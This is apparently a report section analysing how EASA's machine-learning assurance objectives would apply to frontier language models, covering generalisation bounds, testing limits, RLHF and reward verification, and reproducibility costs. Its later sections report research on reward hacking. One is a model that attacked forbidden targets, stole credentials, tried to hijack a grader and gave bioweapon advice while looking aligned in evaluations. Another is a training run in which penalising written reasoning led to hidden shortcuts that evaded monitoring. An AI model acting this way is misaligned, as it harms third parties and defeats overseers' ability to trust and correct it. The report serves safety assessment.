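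### The gap, ε and δ

EASA defines the generalisation gap as

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the model's average error on its training set and E_out is the error to expect in operation, measured in the same way. If a network misreads 1.0% of its training images and would misread 1.4% in service, the gap is 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can measure E_out in advance, so the applicant makes a statement about probability instead:

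P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

The tolerance ε is the largest gap the applicant allows for, and δ limits the chance that the real gap is at least that large. This probability is over the training sets the team might have collected, not over flights. With δ = 0.01, a team that repeated its data collection many times would get a misleading set at most about once in a hundred attempts. In practice, the team has only one set and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

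### The VC bound at frontier scale

EASA's main example of a bound comes from work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971:

G < √[(d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, and logarithms are natural. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is. A family is one architecture with every possible setting of its weights. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that it can sort into two classes in every possible way. For example, straight lines on a plane can split three well-placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. When a family is more flexible, a good fit to the training data is weaker evidence that the model will perform well on new data.

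The bound is loose even for small models. With d = 1,000, a million examples and δ = 0.01, it allows a gap of almost 9 percentage points.

For a frontier model, suppose that N is 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens and that d equals the number of parameters, here 10¹¹. With the same δ, the bound is

√[(10¹¹ × log 300 + 4.6) / (1.5 × 10¹³)] ≈ 0.195

A model with a 2% error rate in training could then have an error rate of almost 22% in operation. That bound is too loose to be useful in a cockpit, but it does exclude higher error rates.

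However, setting d equal to the number of parameters is about right only for simple linear classifiers. In standard deep networks, d grows roughly with the number of parameters × layers × the logarithm of the number of parameters. With 100 layers, that gives 10¹¹ × 100 × 25.3, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁴, which is 17 times the number of tokens. A family that flexible could fit practically any labels on a training set of this size, so a good fit is not evidence that the model will generalise. The formula also breaks down, because log(2N/d) is negative and the result would be the square root of a negative number. Getting back to 0.195 would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, roughly 2,500 times as many as the model had.

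Two other assumptions of the VC bound fail whatever the value of d. The bound assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, while a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The bound also requires independent examples, and each token in a text depends heavily on the ones before it. Counting documents instead of tokens would be easier to defend, but at 1,000 tokens per document, N falls to 1.5 × 10¹⁰, and even the naive d is then too large for the formula.

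EASA concedes that bounds for large models are often too loose "without an unreasonable amount of training data", but leaves room for applicants to use sharper ones later. The MLEAP team's calculations, in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), show how large the problem already is for models far below frontier size. The team computed four different bounds for each of its three aviation tasks after training:

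| Task | Parameters | Tightest bound | Loosest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| Damage detection | 7 million | 15 | 4,642 |
| Speech transcription | 310 million | 7 | 16,425 |

The team called the bounds for the two larger models vacuous, meaning too loose to exclude any outcome, but noted that these models still satisfy LM-14 because the gap measured on the test set is smaller than the bound. This is a flaw in the objective, since a looser bound is easier to satisfy and EASA sets no maximum ε under either LM-04 or LM-14. LM-14 is informative only if the bound is tight, because a test result outside a tight bound suggests that the test data come from a different distribution or that somebody made a mistake.

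Even the tight bounds for ACAS Xu do not limit how often the drone gets bad advice, because they apply to the average error in cost. The networks estimate the cost of each possible manoeuvre, and the system recommends the one with the lowest cost. The costs of two manoeuvres can differ by as little as 1%, so a small error in the estimates can change the advice. Under LM-09, EASA has applicants explain any difference between the metric they bounded and the one they use for final performance. For a language model, most of the argument would have to rest on that explanation.

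An applicant can tighten a bound by shrinking the model. In a trial on small pictures of clothing, the MLEAP team cut a network from 8.3 million parameters to about 425,000, and one bound on the gap between training loss and true loss fell from 14.4 to 0.8. Training loss was about 0.2, so the true loss was probably below 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 37%. Accuracy on the test set fell from 91% to 89%, and the guarantee was still much weaker than this measured result.

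### LM-07 and the case for simpler models

LM-07 reflects the same preference for small models. EASA wants a model family complex enough to keep bias low, but not so complex that variance is high, and permits a simpler model with more bias if it still meets its performance requirements. This follows the textbook picture, in which error on new data first falls as models become more complex, then rises as they start to fit noise.

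Experiments since about 2016 have complicated that picture. Image networks that generalise well can also memorise a training set when all its labels are replaced with random ones. Their training error is then zero, but they do no better than guessing on new data. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the amount of data must allow for this case, so it has to be loose for the real labels too. A useful bound must account for the weights that training produced, or for how the optimiser found them.

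Researchers have also observed "double descent". As a network grows, its error on new data can rise to a peak near the size at which it only just fits the training set, and then fall again. Beyond the peak, a developer that chooses a smaller model to avoid variance might increase the error.

This is less of a problem for LM-07 than its wording suggests, because EASA also notes that applicants usually select the model with the lowest error on the validation set. That practice favours a larger model whenever its validation error is lower. Estimating variance is harder to scale, because methods EASA suggests, such as k-fold sampling and bootstrapping, require repeated training. A frontier developer could repeatedly train small versions of its model, but the evidence would then be about those versions. LM-07 is also written for supervised learning, so a developer that classed pretraining as unsupervised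 might not have to meet the objective for that stage.

Overfitting is seldom the main worry in pretraining, because developers often pass over most of the corpus only once. During that pass, the model predicts each batch of text before the optimiser learns from it, so the recorded loss measures performance on unseen text, apart from duplicates. The generalisation gap for next-token prediction is therefore probably small. However, people rely on frontier models for other tasks, and a small gap in next-token prediction does not show that a model will perform well on them.

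### Compression bounds for language models

Compression gives a formal version of this reassurance. Few models have short descriptions, so if one of them fits a very large dataset, luck is an unlikely explanation. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2023) used this idea to derive the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. The bounds were better for larger models, which were also more compressible. But the method needed extreme compression, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

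A follow-up by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, removed that drawback. They counted tokens instead of documents, which gave them a far larger sample. Their proof doesn't assume that tokens are independent, because it treats each one as drawn conditionally on the tokens before it. They also compressed finished models simply by storing each weight in two to four bits. This produced non-vacuous bounds for models as large as Meta's LLaMA2-70B, on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens.

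Their bound has the form

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √[(log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of tokens, and log(1/P) is roughly 0.69 times the compressed model's size in bits. Δ is the range of possible losses on one token. Log loss normally has no upper limit, so the team bounded it by mixing a small share α of uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which keeps every token's probability above zero.

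For a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bits per weight, the bound adds roughly 3.6 bits per token to the training loss. The model takes up 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, and the square root is about 0.20. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and α = 0.1, Δ is log₂(1 + 0.9 × 32,000 ÷ 0.1), or about 18 bits. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15 bits, so the bound can easily be non-vacuous. But each extra bit halves the probability that the model gives to the right token, so 3.6 bits means about a twelfth of the probability it gave in training. Tuning α would improve the bound somewhat, and estimating the training loss from a subsample would worsen it.

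For a model of Kimi K2's size, with a trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, the same settings add about 3.8 bits. The bound barely loosens as models grow, as long as the developer adds data along with parameters and the larger model still works at two bits per weight. A frontier developer could therefore meet LM-04 with a non-vacuous bound, which is more than EASA expected in 2024.

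The developer would have bounded only the average loss if the next tokens were redrawn in contexts from the training data. The bound does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so a model cannot do well by repeating its training data. They also estimated this loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the models belong to one family and improve with size, so almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

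The bound also does not measure harm. The web contains recipes for poisons, and a perfect predictor of web text would complete them correctly. The chat versions of LLaMA had looser bounds than the base versions because fine-tuning for dialogue made them worse at predicting the next token. A regulator who ranked models by this bound could therefore prefer a base model to one trained to refuse harmful requests.

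Rare failures also barely change an average. With the settings above, a mistake on one token in a million adds at most 0.000018 bits to the average loss. The 3.6-bit allowance is 200,000 times larger, so a model with many users could fail this way constantly and stay well within the bound.

### Bounds from testing alone

EASA's fallback is to derive the bound from the test set, without regard to the model's complexity. Suppose that the applicant fixes one model, draws n independent cases from operation and marks each answer right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of cases needed:

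n ≥ log(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is 4.6 ÷ 0.0002, or about 23,000 cases. That covers only the dangerous direction, in which the true error rate is higher than the measured one. EASA defines the gap as an absolute value, so read strictly, the bound must cover both directions. This replaces 1/δ with 2/δ and raises the number of cases to about 26,500.

The formula does not include the number of parameters. The same 23,000 cases are enough for a network with a thousand weights or a trillion, so this bound scales to frontier models. Its drawback, which EASA acknowledges, is that it requires a large labelled test set.

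The MLEAP team nevertheless found that Kawaguchi's bound, from the 2018 work that EASA cites for this fallback, was vacuous for its aviation models. This was because a bound of this type has to hold for every model that the applicant might choose based on the results, and the team treated that set as infinite. With k candidates fixed in advance, log(1/δ) becomes log(k/δ), so 20 candidates would need about 38,000 cases. An applicant that freezes a single model before drawing the test set avoids the problem. If engineers use the results to design the next candidate, no fixed k applies.

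Independent messages are hard to collect because messages from the same controller on the same shift share an accent, a microphone and a traffic pattern. If messages come in groups of 50 and the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is roughly n ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1), where n is the number of messages. The 23,000 messages would then be equivalent to only about 3,900 independent ones.

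Hoeffding's inequality also gives a looser bound than necessary when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the limit of about 3/n introduced earlier. One failure raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. An applicant that tested 23,000 messages without a failure could claim a failure rate below 0.013%, much tighter than the one-percentage-point tolerance from Hoeffding.

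The MLEAP team suggested supplementing bounds with other quantitative checks, including conformal prediction, in which the system returns a set of possible answers instead of one. For the radio frequency reader, engineers could use 1,000 labelled messages to choose a cut-off at which the set contains the right frequency 99% of the time. That rate then carries over to new messages from the same distribution, whatever model the system uses, and the display could stay blank whenever the set contains more than one frequency. However, the 99% is an average, so the set could contain the right frequency every time for clear speech and only 80% of the time for a heavy accent. It is also unclear what the set would contain for open-ended answers.

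### Very low failure rates

Under LM-09, EASA wants measured performance fed back into the safety assessment for machine learning, but not for conventional software. This raises the question of how low a failure rate testing can support.

Suppose that the frequency reader handles 20 messages an hour and, pessimistically, that every wrong suggestion causes the failure condition. The table gives the number of independent messages that the reader would have to process without error for 95% confidence. As before, it allows three minutes to annotate each message.

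| Failure condition | Permitted rate per hour | Permitted rate per message | Messages needed | Annotation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 | 1.7 working years |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 million | 170 working years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 600 million | 17,000 working years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 60 billion | 1.7 million working years |

A small team could meet the requirement in the first row. The second becomes realistic if something else catches most errors. If pilots notice 99 out of 100 wrong suggestions, the requirement falls back to 60,000 messages, but the applicant then needs evidence that pilots catch errors at that rate. The last two rows are not feasible.

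Researchers in software reliability have made this argument since the early 1990s, and it applies to all software, not only neural networks. Better statistical methods do not avoid it. If every failure rate seems equally plausible before testing, then after T hours without a failure, the probability of running another t hours without one is T/(T + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and an even chance of lasting another billion would take a billion hours of testing. Stronger confidence has to come from beliefs that were justified before the test started.

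For conventional software, the development process helps to justify those beliefs. A frontier model has much less of this support, so its safety case depends more on testing, in the range where testing is weakest.

Redundancy could help if the models fail independently. Two models that each fail once in 100,000 hours would then both fail in the same hour only once in 10¹⁰ hours. But frontier models learn from much of the same web text and may share the same misconceptions. To show that they do not fail together, the applicant would have to measure joint failures at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is harder than the original problem.

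### Shifts in use, and adversaries

Every figure so far assumes that operational inputs come from the same distribution as the test cases. Cima and colleagues call this match "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. If a share q of operational inputs comes from conditions missing from the tests, the true error rate can exceed the tested rate by up to q. With 1% unfamiliar traffic, no number of tests can by itself guarantee an error rate below 1%. To support a claimed error rate of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per message, the tests would have to match real traffic almost that precisely, and nobody can know the distribution of real traffic so exactly.

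The MLEAP team saw a mild version of this problem during training. It enlarged its set of 60,000 clothing pictures with slightly rotated and shifted copies. Error on the unaltered test pictures fell until the training set reached about 100,000 pictures, then rose as more altered copies made the training set less like the test set.

A defined operational design domain (ODD) and an input monitor can keep q small for the frequency reader, but not for a general assistant, because its users keep finding new uses for it.

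Adversaries cause a worse problem, because they choose inputs in response to the model. Suppose one request in ten million makes an assistant give dangerous instructions. Thirty million random tests without a failure would support a limit at about that level, and the limit might well hold for ordinary users. But an attacker who searches for the right wording has to find it only once. After they post it online, the failure rate depends on how many people copy it, and neither a training bound nor a test bound can limit that. The adversarial tests under LM-13 are worthwhile, but a search that finds no failures does not establish a failure rate.

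### Forecasting rare behaviour

A right-or-wrong score discards information that might make rare failures easier to predict. If a model refuses a dangerous request, the test records a pass, whether the model would have complied once in a hundred attempts or once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability of compliance, or "elicitation probability", for each request and used the highest values to predict how the model would behave over many more requests.

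Their method uses a pattern in the extreme values. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. With each tenfold increase in n, −log₁₀ p tends to shrink by a constant factor. Suppose that p is 10⁻⁶ for the worst request in a hundred and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in a thousand. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its value. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, where p is about 1.7%. A developer that had never seen the model comply could then predict that some request among 100,000 would succeed about once in 60 attempts. In practice, the team fitted this trend to the ten highest values in each evaluation set.

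Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. Across all settings, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low, making the model look safer than it was, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values.

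Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which takes less compute than assessing whether an answer would be useful to a poisoner. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct in three-quarters of cases. The team also forecast choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under different system prompts, but they used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when free to choose its own actions.

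These forecasts improve on counting failures, but they are not bounds in EASA's sense. They have no δ, and being within a factor of ten most of the time would not satisfy a safety assessor. The developer also has to know which behaviour to look for. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and operational requests come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. The bounds have the same two weaknesses. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting during deployment would help when the distribution changes, because the developer could keep updating the forecast on current traffic.

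They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, although they expect the method to work over a wider range. For the frequency reader, an applicant could measure how much probability the model gives to wrong frequencies, even on messages it reads correctly. Extending a forecast by three orders of magnitude from the 60,000 messages needed for a minor failure condition would take it to 60 million messages. That is ten times the number needed for a major condition, but a tenth of the number needed for a hazardous one.

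## Verifying the learning process when training uses reinforcement learning

EASA's objectives for learning process verification require more than a test score, which shows how one finished model did on one set of inputs. Reinforcement learning makes these objectives harder to meet because the model learns from its own attempts and the reward may differ from what the developer wanted.

### What EASA asks beyond a test score

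| Objective | What the applicant examines | What changes with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LM-08 | Mean and variance of the error on the training set | Attempts have rewards but no labelled errors |
| LM-10 | Behaviour against each requirement | The reward may already have used the same test |
| LM-11 | Effects of changed data, wrong labels, random starting weights, optimiser and settings | The model generates its own training data, so small changes can grow |
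| LM-12 | Effects of ordinary input disturbances across the ODD | The model's actions affect its later inputs |
| LM-13 | Edge cases, inputs from outside the ODD and attacks | Training itself searches for weaknesses in the reward |

LM-08 fits reinforcement learning worst. Under LM-02, the developer sets acceptable levels of bias and variance only for supervised learning, so a reinforcement learning stage has no levels to meet. But EASA also tells applicants to look for systematic causes of errors on the training data. This advice applies well to reinforcement learning, where the equivalent is to read attempts that earned a high reward and check whether they deserved it.

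Verifying stability under LM-12 is harder when a model acts over many steps, because the chance of error accumulates. If an ordinary disturbance has an independent 0.1% chance of pushing the model off course at each step, the model will stay on course through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. A test that disturbs one input and examines one output would make the same model look very stable.

Formal methods, which MLEAP found to scale poorly, offer little help with LM-13 here. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts how researchers used the Reluplex solver to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. A trillion-parameter model is nearly 80 million times larger than those networks, so its developer will depend mainly on tests.

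### Reinforcement learning in EASA's guidance

EASA's definition of reinforcement learning in Issue 02 bases rewards on how an agent's actions affect its training environment. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not set out the new objectives for reinforcement learning, but mefby reports that the first V includes scenarios, which suggests that EASA has training in simulation in mind. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations, reinforcement learning is still only a planned extension to the binding rules.

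*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that fits the Issue 02 definition very closely. The agent trains in BluebirdDT, a simulation of en route airspace that uses data on more than 20 million flights from NATS, the UK's main air traffic service. It can change an aircraft's heading or altitude. Its reward has separate terms for following the route, keeping aircraft apart and avoiding excessive commands. An assessor can read that reward, question the weight of each term and compare the simulator with real traffic.

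Methods for assuring reinforcement learning tend to start from similar cases. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a framework for safety arguments about machine learning, and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. In *RL-STPA* (2026), analysts divide a drone's task into subtasks, identify unsafe actions and how they could lead to a loss, and change the training to prevent them. They repeat this cycle until the remaining loss scenarios are acceptable for the mission.

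That cycle could also work for language models, as long as analysts can think of the unsafe actions. The definition fits less well, because a chat model answering a question has no environment like airspace to act on, and in RLHF the "effect" of its answer is a score from another neural network.

### RLHF, step by step

In the first step of RLHF, raters compare answers. The developer has to verify the raters' instructions and competence, and whether the requests resemble those in the intended use. Rater error also limits every later check. If each label matches the true preference 80% of the time, two raters whose mistakes are independent would agree only 68% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would match only 80% of the labels. A reward model that ranked 90% of pairs correctly would match 74%. A developer that doesn't know its raters' error rate can't tell from the 74% whether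 to improve the reward model or the labels.

Next, the developer trains the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where a is the answer the rater preferred. This is ordinary supervised learning, so most of the W's data and learning objectives apply directly. The reward model's intended function is to rank answers as competent raters would. The model needs an independent test set, and a stability requirement might be that rewording an answer without changing its meaning should barely change its score.

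The reward model's operational design domain (ODD) is harder to specify in advance because its inputs are requests paired with answers, and the answers change as the language model learns. A reward model that ranks the starting model's answers well may be outside its ODD by the end of training.

In the last step, the optimiser adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. If drift is the usual measure, called KL divergence, the ideal solution for any one request has a simple form:

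new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it two points above every alternative. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the model then gives it 99.8% of the time. With β = 0.2, the factor is e¹⁰, and the model gives the bad answer about 2% of the time. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would almost certainly miss the mistake. The choice of β largely determines how much damage such a mistake can do.

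Real training falls short of this ideal, partly because the optimiser can reinforce an answer only after the model has produced it. The developer can still use the formula to decide what to verify at this step. They should have fresh raters judge answers throughout training, and look for the point where the raters' approval stops rising but the reward does not.

For LM-13, EASA suggests using optimisation tools to search, as an adversary would, for inputs that defeat a model, then retraining the model on those inputs. RLHF runs this search against the reward model even if the developer doesn't intend it. The developer can send the highest-scoring answers back to raters and retrain the reward model on their judgements.

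Daedalean took no credit for its training software and verified only the final model. An applicant could propose the same for a reward model, treating it as part of the training environment under LM-03 because it is not installed on the aircraft. The argument is less convincing for a reward model because an error in it can train the language model into one specific behaviour that no test includes, while a fault in a numerical library would probably reduce performance in general, where tests would show it. The principle in EASA's conference paper also supports qualifying the reward model, since training relies on millions of scores that nobody checks independently.

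The reward model therefore needs its own W-shaped process, without the steps for converting a model to run on an aircraft. If another language model replaces the human raters, that model also needs its own process, and so might the reward model used to train it.

### When a checker takes the place of labels

Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning avoids some of this regress because a program can check many of the results. The developer builds an environment with a task, any tools the model may use, and a checker.

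In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the optimiser weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 passes, it gets a weight of about +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If they all fail, none of them has any effect. A rare success therefore strongly influences training, and the optimiser cannot distinguish a legitimate success from a cheat.

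This makes tasks with no honest solution dangerous, because only an attempt that exploits a fault can earn a reward. Anthropic has added such a task to its pre-release evaluations, a misconfigured security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

Very hard tasks are nearly as risky. Suppose the model solves 1% of them, and the checker accepts every right answer along with 2% of the wrong ones. Of every 10,000 attempts, 100 are rewarded correctly and 198 by mistake, so about two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The same checker would do little harm on tasks that the model usually solves. An assessor therefore needs to know both the checker's error rate and how hard the tasks are for the model at each point in training.

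Most of these environments are conventional software. Engineers can write requirements for a checker, trace its code to them and test whether the model can reach the answer file or alter its own score. This is an advantage over RLHF, but doing it for every environment takes a lot of work. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a respected coding benchmark were broken, which suggests that developers often don't get it right.

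### Whether a reward can serve as a requirement

Reinforcement learning would fit the W-shaped process well if the reward could also serve as a requirement, because the developer would then have an exact statement of what the model should do. In simple cases, the reward can come close to this. For the radio frequency reader, a program could award one point for the right frequency and nothing for any other answer.

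Requirements and rewards differ when a system has several aims. A requirement is a condition the system must meet, while a reward is a total in which success at one aim can offset failure at another. Suppose an air traffic agent earns one point for every minute an aircraft stays on its route and loses 1,000 points if two aircraft come too close. A ten-minute detour would remove a 0.5% risk of that happening. The agent would give up ten points to avoid an average loss of five, so it learns to accept the risk. With a penalty of 10,000 points, it would take the detour, but it would still accept a 0.05% risk rather than take the same detour.

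The reward is also a poor test of the model trained on it. A developer that trains a model to satisfy a checker and then uses the same checker for LM-10 has in effect tested on its training data. The developer has to derive the LM-10 evidence from the requirement independently of the reward, for example by using new recordings and annotators who had no part in designing the reward.

EASA's existing categories suggest that the reward is better treated as a design choice that must serve the requirements, since LM-02 has the developer explain how the cost function relates to the performance metrics. The reward also resembles a derived requirement, so it belongs in the safety assessment. A safety engineer would then see the 1,000-point penalty before training and could work out what level of risk it permits.

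### Reward hacking in production training

Reward hacking means earning a reward without completing the task as intended. To study its effects on a large model, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a model comparable in size to the company's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible proxy for what a real training run would produce without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating.

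The cheating spread beyond the training tasks. In one simulated security exercise, the team told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and that targets outside the exercise were off limits. Hacker-Opus described third-party infrastructure as real and attacked it anyway. In another simulation, based on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it stole credentials for a computing cluster, used Hugging Face to look for the answer key and tried to hijack the grader. In a third, it carried out an attack after reading notes from an earlier agent that had considered one and stopped for ethical reasons. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons.

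The checkpoint this training started from never made an unauthorised attack. That comparison links the change to the training, but does not show how much was due to the faulty environments and how much to the amount of reinforcement learning. The attacks also took place in simulations, and the team chose the training environments for their faults. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a "plausible risk factor" behind the real incidents, which seems about right.

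Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when it had no clear grader to satisfy or could gain nothing by misbehaving, which is the more troubling result for an assessor. The team found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, and concluded that it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that anything is wrong. A developer could cover every requirement under LM-10 and still pass this model if none of the test cases rewarded cheating.

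Anthropic has had the same problem with its own audits. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, it reported that it had no warning from pre-release auditing of misalignment this severe. It is now fixing or removing environments that reward such behaviour, though it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models become more capable.

These results support aviation's preference for examining the process as well as the product. An inspector who reviewed the 80 environments could have found the faults that the model learned to exploit. Finding them would have provided a warning that ordinary tests of the finished model did not.

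A sensible penalty can also do harm when it is applied to the wrong part of a model's output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model's admissions would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

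The cause was an ordinary mistake of the kind the V-shaped process is good at catching. Engineers could have written a requirement that the reasoning must not affect the penalty, then tested it by changing only the reasoning and checking that the penalty stayed the same. An applicant that takes minimal credit for its training environment under LM-03 may skip some of the easiest and most useful checks.

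### Whether anyone can afford LM-11

EASA wants the LM-11 analysis to help show that the learning process is repeatable, but a training run is hard to repeat exactly on a large cluster. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Thousands of processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. In reinforcement learning, one such difference can change a word in the model's attempt at a task, which can then change the rest of the attempt, its reward and the next update.

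EASA does not ask for identical weights, and similar behaviour would be enough, but luck can affect behaviour too. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying a certain cheat on each attempt, and training includes a million attempts in which the cheat would work. About 63% of runs would discover the cheat, and the optimiser could then reinforce it. A clean result from one run would therefore be weak evidence that the next run would also be clean.

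After five training runs without a failure, a developer could be 95% confident that fewer than half of all runs would fail. Showing that fewer than one in ten would fail, with the same confidence, takes 29 runs without a failure. DeepSeek reported that the final training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million processor hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier research. Post-training took only 5,000 of those hours. The last two rows below are hypothetical cases in which reinforcement learning accounts for half of the cost.

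| What the developer repeats | One run | Five runs | 29 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of DeepSeek-V3's training | $5.6 million | $28 million | $162 million |
| DeepSeek-V3's post-training | $10,000 | $50,000 | $290,000 |
| A run 100 times as expensive | $560 million | $2.8 billion | $16 billion |
| Reinforcement learning in that run | $280 million | $1.4 billion | $8.1 billion |

Repeating DeepSeek-V3's post-training would take very little compute, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so it is a poor guide to current models. For the hypothetical larger run, even five repetitions of the reinforcement learning stage would take more than twice as much compute as the original training run. In this direct form, LM-11 is therefore practical for a modest fine-tuning stage but not for a whole frontier run.

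Experiments on small replicas can replace some of the evidence. A developer could train dozens of small models with different seeds, compare values of β and measure how much the results vary. It could also fit a trend to models of increasing size and extrapolate to the full run. Extrapolation works best for quantities that change smoothly with size, such as average reward.

Small replicas of a training run are least reliable for revealing cheats that take skill. If a small model has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding an exploit on each attempt, it has a 0.1% chance of finding it in a million attempts. A larger model with a one-in-10,000 chance would find it about a hundred times in the same number of attempts. The small runs would look stable because the models were too weak to misbehave. For example, a model that can't navigate a computing cluster won't steal credentials from it, however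 poorly designed its tasks are. Developers can partly compensate by planting easy exploits in the replicas' environments, which would show how quickly training reinforces a cheat once a model finds it.

Retraining also provides evidence about other models trained by the same process, rather than about the model that will enter service. For a single fixed model, direct tests matter more. LM-11 becomes more important when a supplier releases frequent updates, since each new version comes from another run of that process.

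### One W for each stage, or one around them all

EASA's W-shaped process has one learning phase, but a frontier model goes through several. An applicant could complete a W for each phase, treating the model from one phase as an input to the next. Or it could apply a single W to the whole sequence and verify the final model.

Using a separate W for each training stage makes faults easier to locate. If a model starts cheating after reasoning training, the developer can go back to the environments used in that stage and leave pretraining alone. Each stage can also have suitable objectives, such as labelling requirements for rater comparisons and software assurance for checkers.

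The weakness is that later training can invalidate earlier evidence. The checkpoint that became Hacker-Opus would have passed a test for unauthorised attacks, but the result would no longer have held after the next stage of training. Poisoned data can also introduce a flaw at an early stage that appears only later, as with the backdoors described earlier, which almost never worked until after post-training.

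Some evidence suggests that good properties can survive reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning data to a model that had only been pretrained. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from those two stages rather than from later ones such as reinforcement learning. If that holds for a given model, evidence from the fine-tuning stage keeps much of its value. Google DeepMind warns against extending the finding to other model families or assuming it will hold for future versions of Gemini. Hacker-Opus supports that caution, because reinforcement learning on faulty environments drastically changed its behaviour.

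A single outer W avoids out-of-date evidence, but it can miss faults that a later stage hides without fixing. Suppose a base model can explain how to make a poison, and later training teaches it to refuse. Tests of the final model would record the refusals, but evidence from the earlier stage would show that the model had the knowledge and that an attacker might still be able to extract it. With only the outer W, the developer would also struggle to tell which stage had caused a failure, and repeating the entire run would be the most expensive way to find out.

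The most defensible arrangement is to base approval on the outer W, use the inner Ws to find faults, and repeat each stage's tests after every later stage. With four stages, that means 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 rounds of testing instead of four, and the last round uses a fresh test set. If the developer interleaves stages, there will be no clean boundaries between the inner Ws, so it will have to choose the checkpoints at which to test.

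## From the trained model to the running model

Even if a developer repeats its tests after the last stage of training, the tested model differs somewhat from the one people will use. Before the model enters service, engineers remove whatever it needed only for training, convert it to another format, often store its weights less precisely, and move it to different processors. The second half of the W covers these changes. Frontier developers should find this half easier to adopt than the first, because engineers can compare two versions of a model without knowing what the model is for.

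### What has to survive conversion

Engineers first freeze the model by turning its weights into constants and deleting the parts that update them. They then convert and optimise it for the target computer. To check these changes under IMP-04 and IMP-06, EASA has the applicant set tolerances for differences in output and list the properties the model must keep, such as accuracy and stability.

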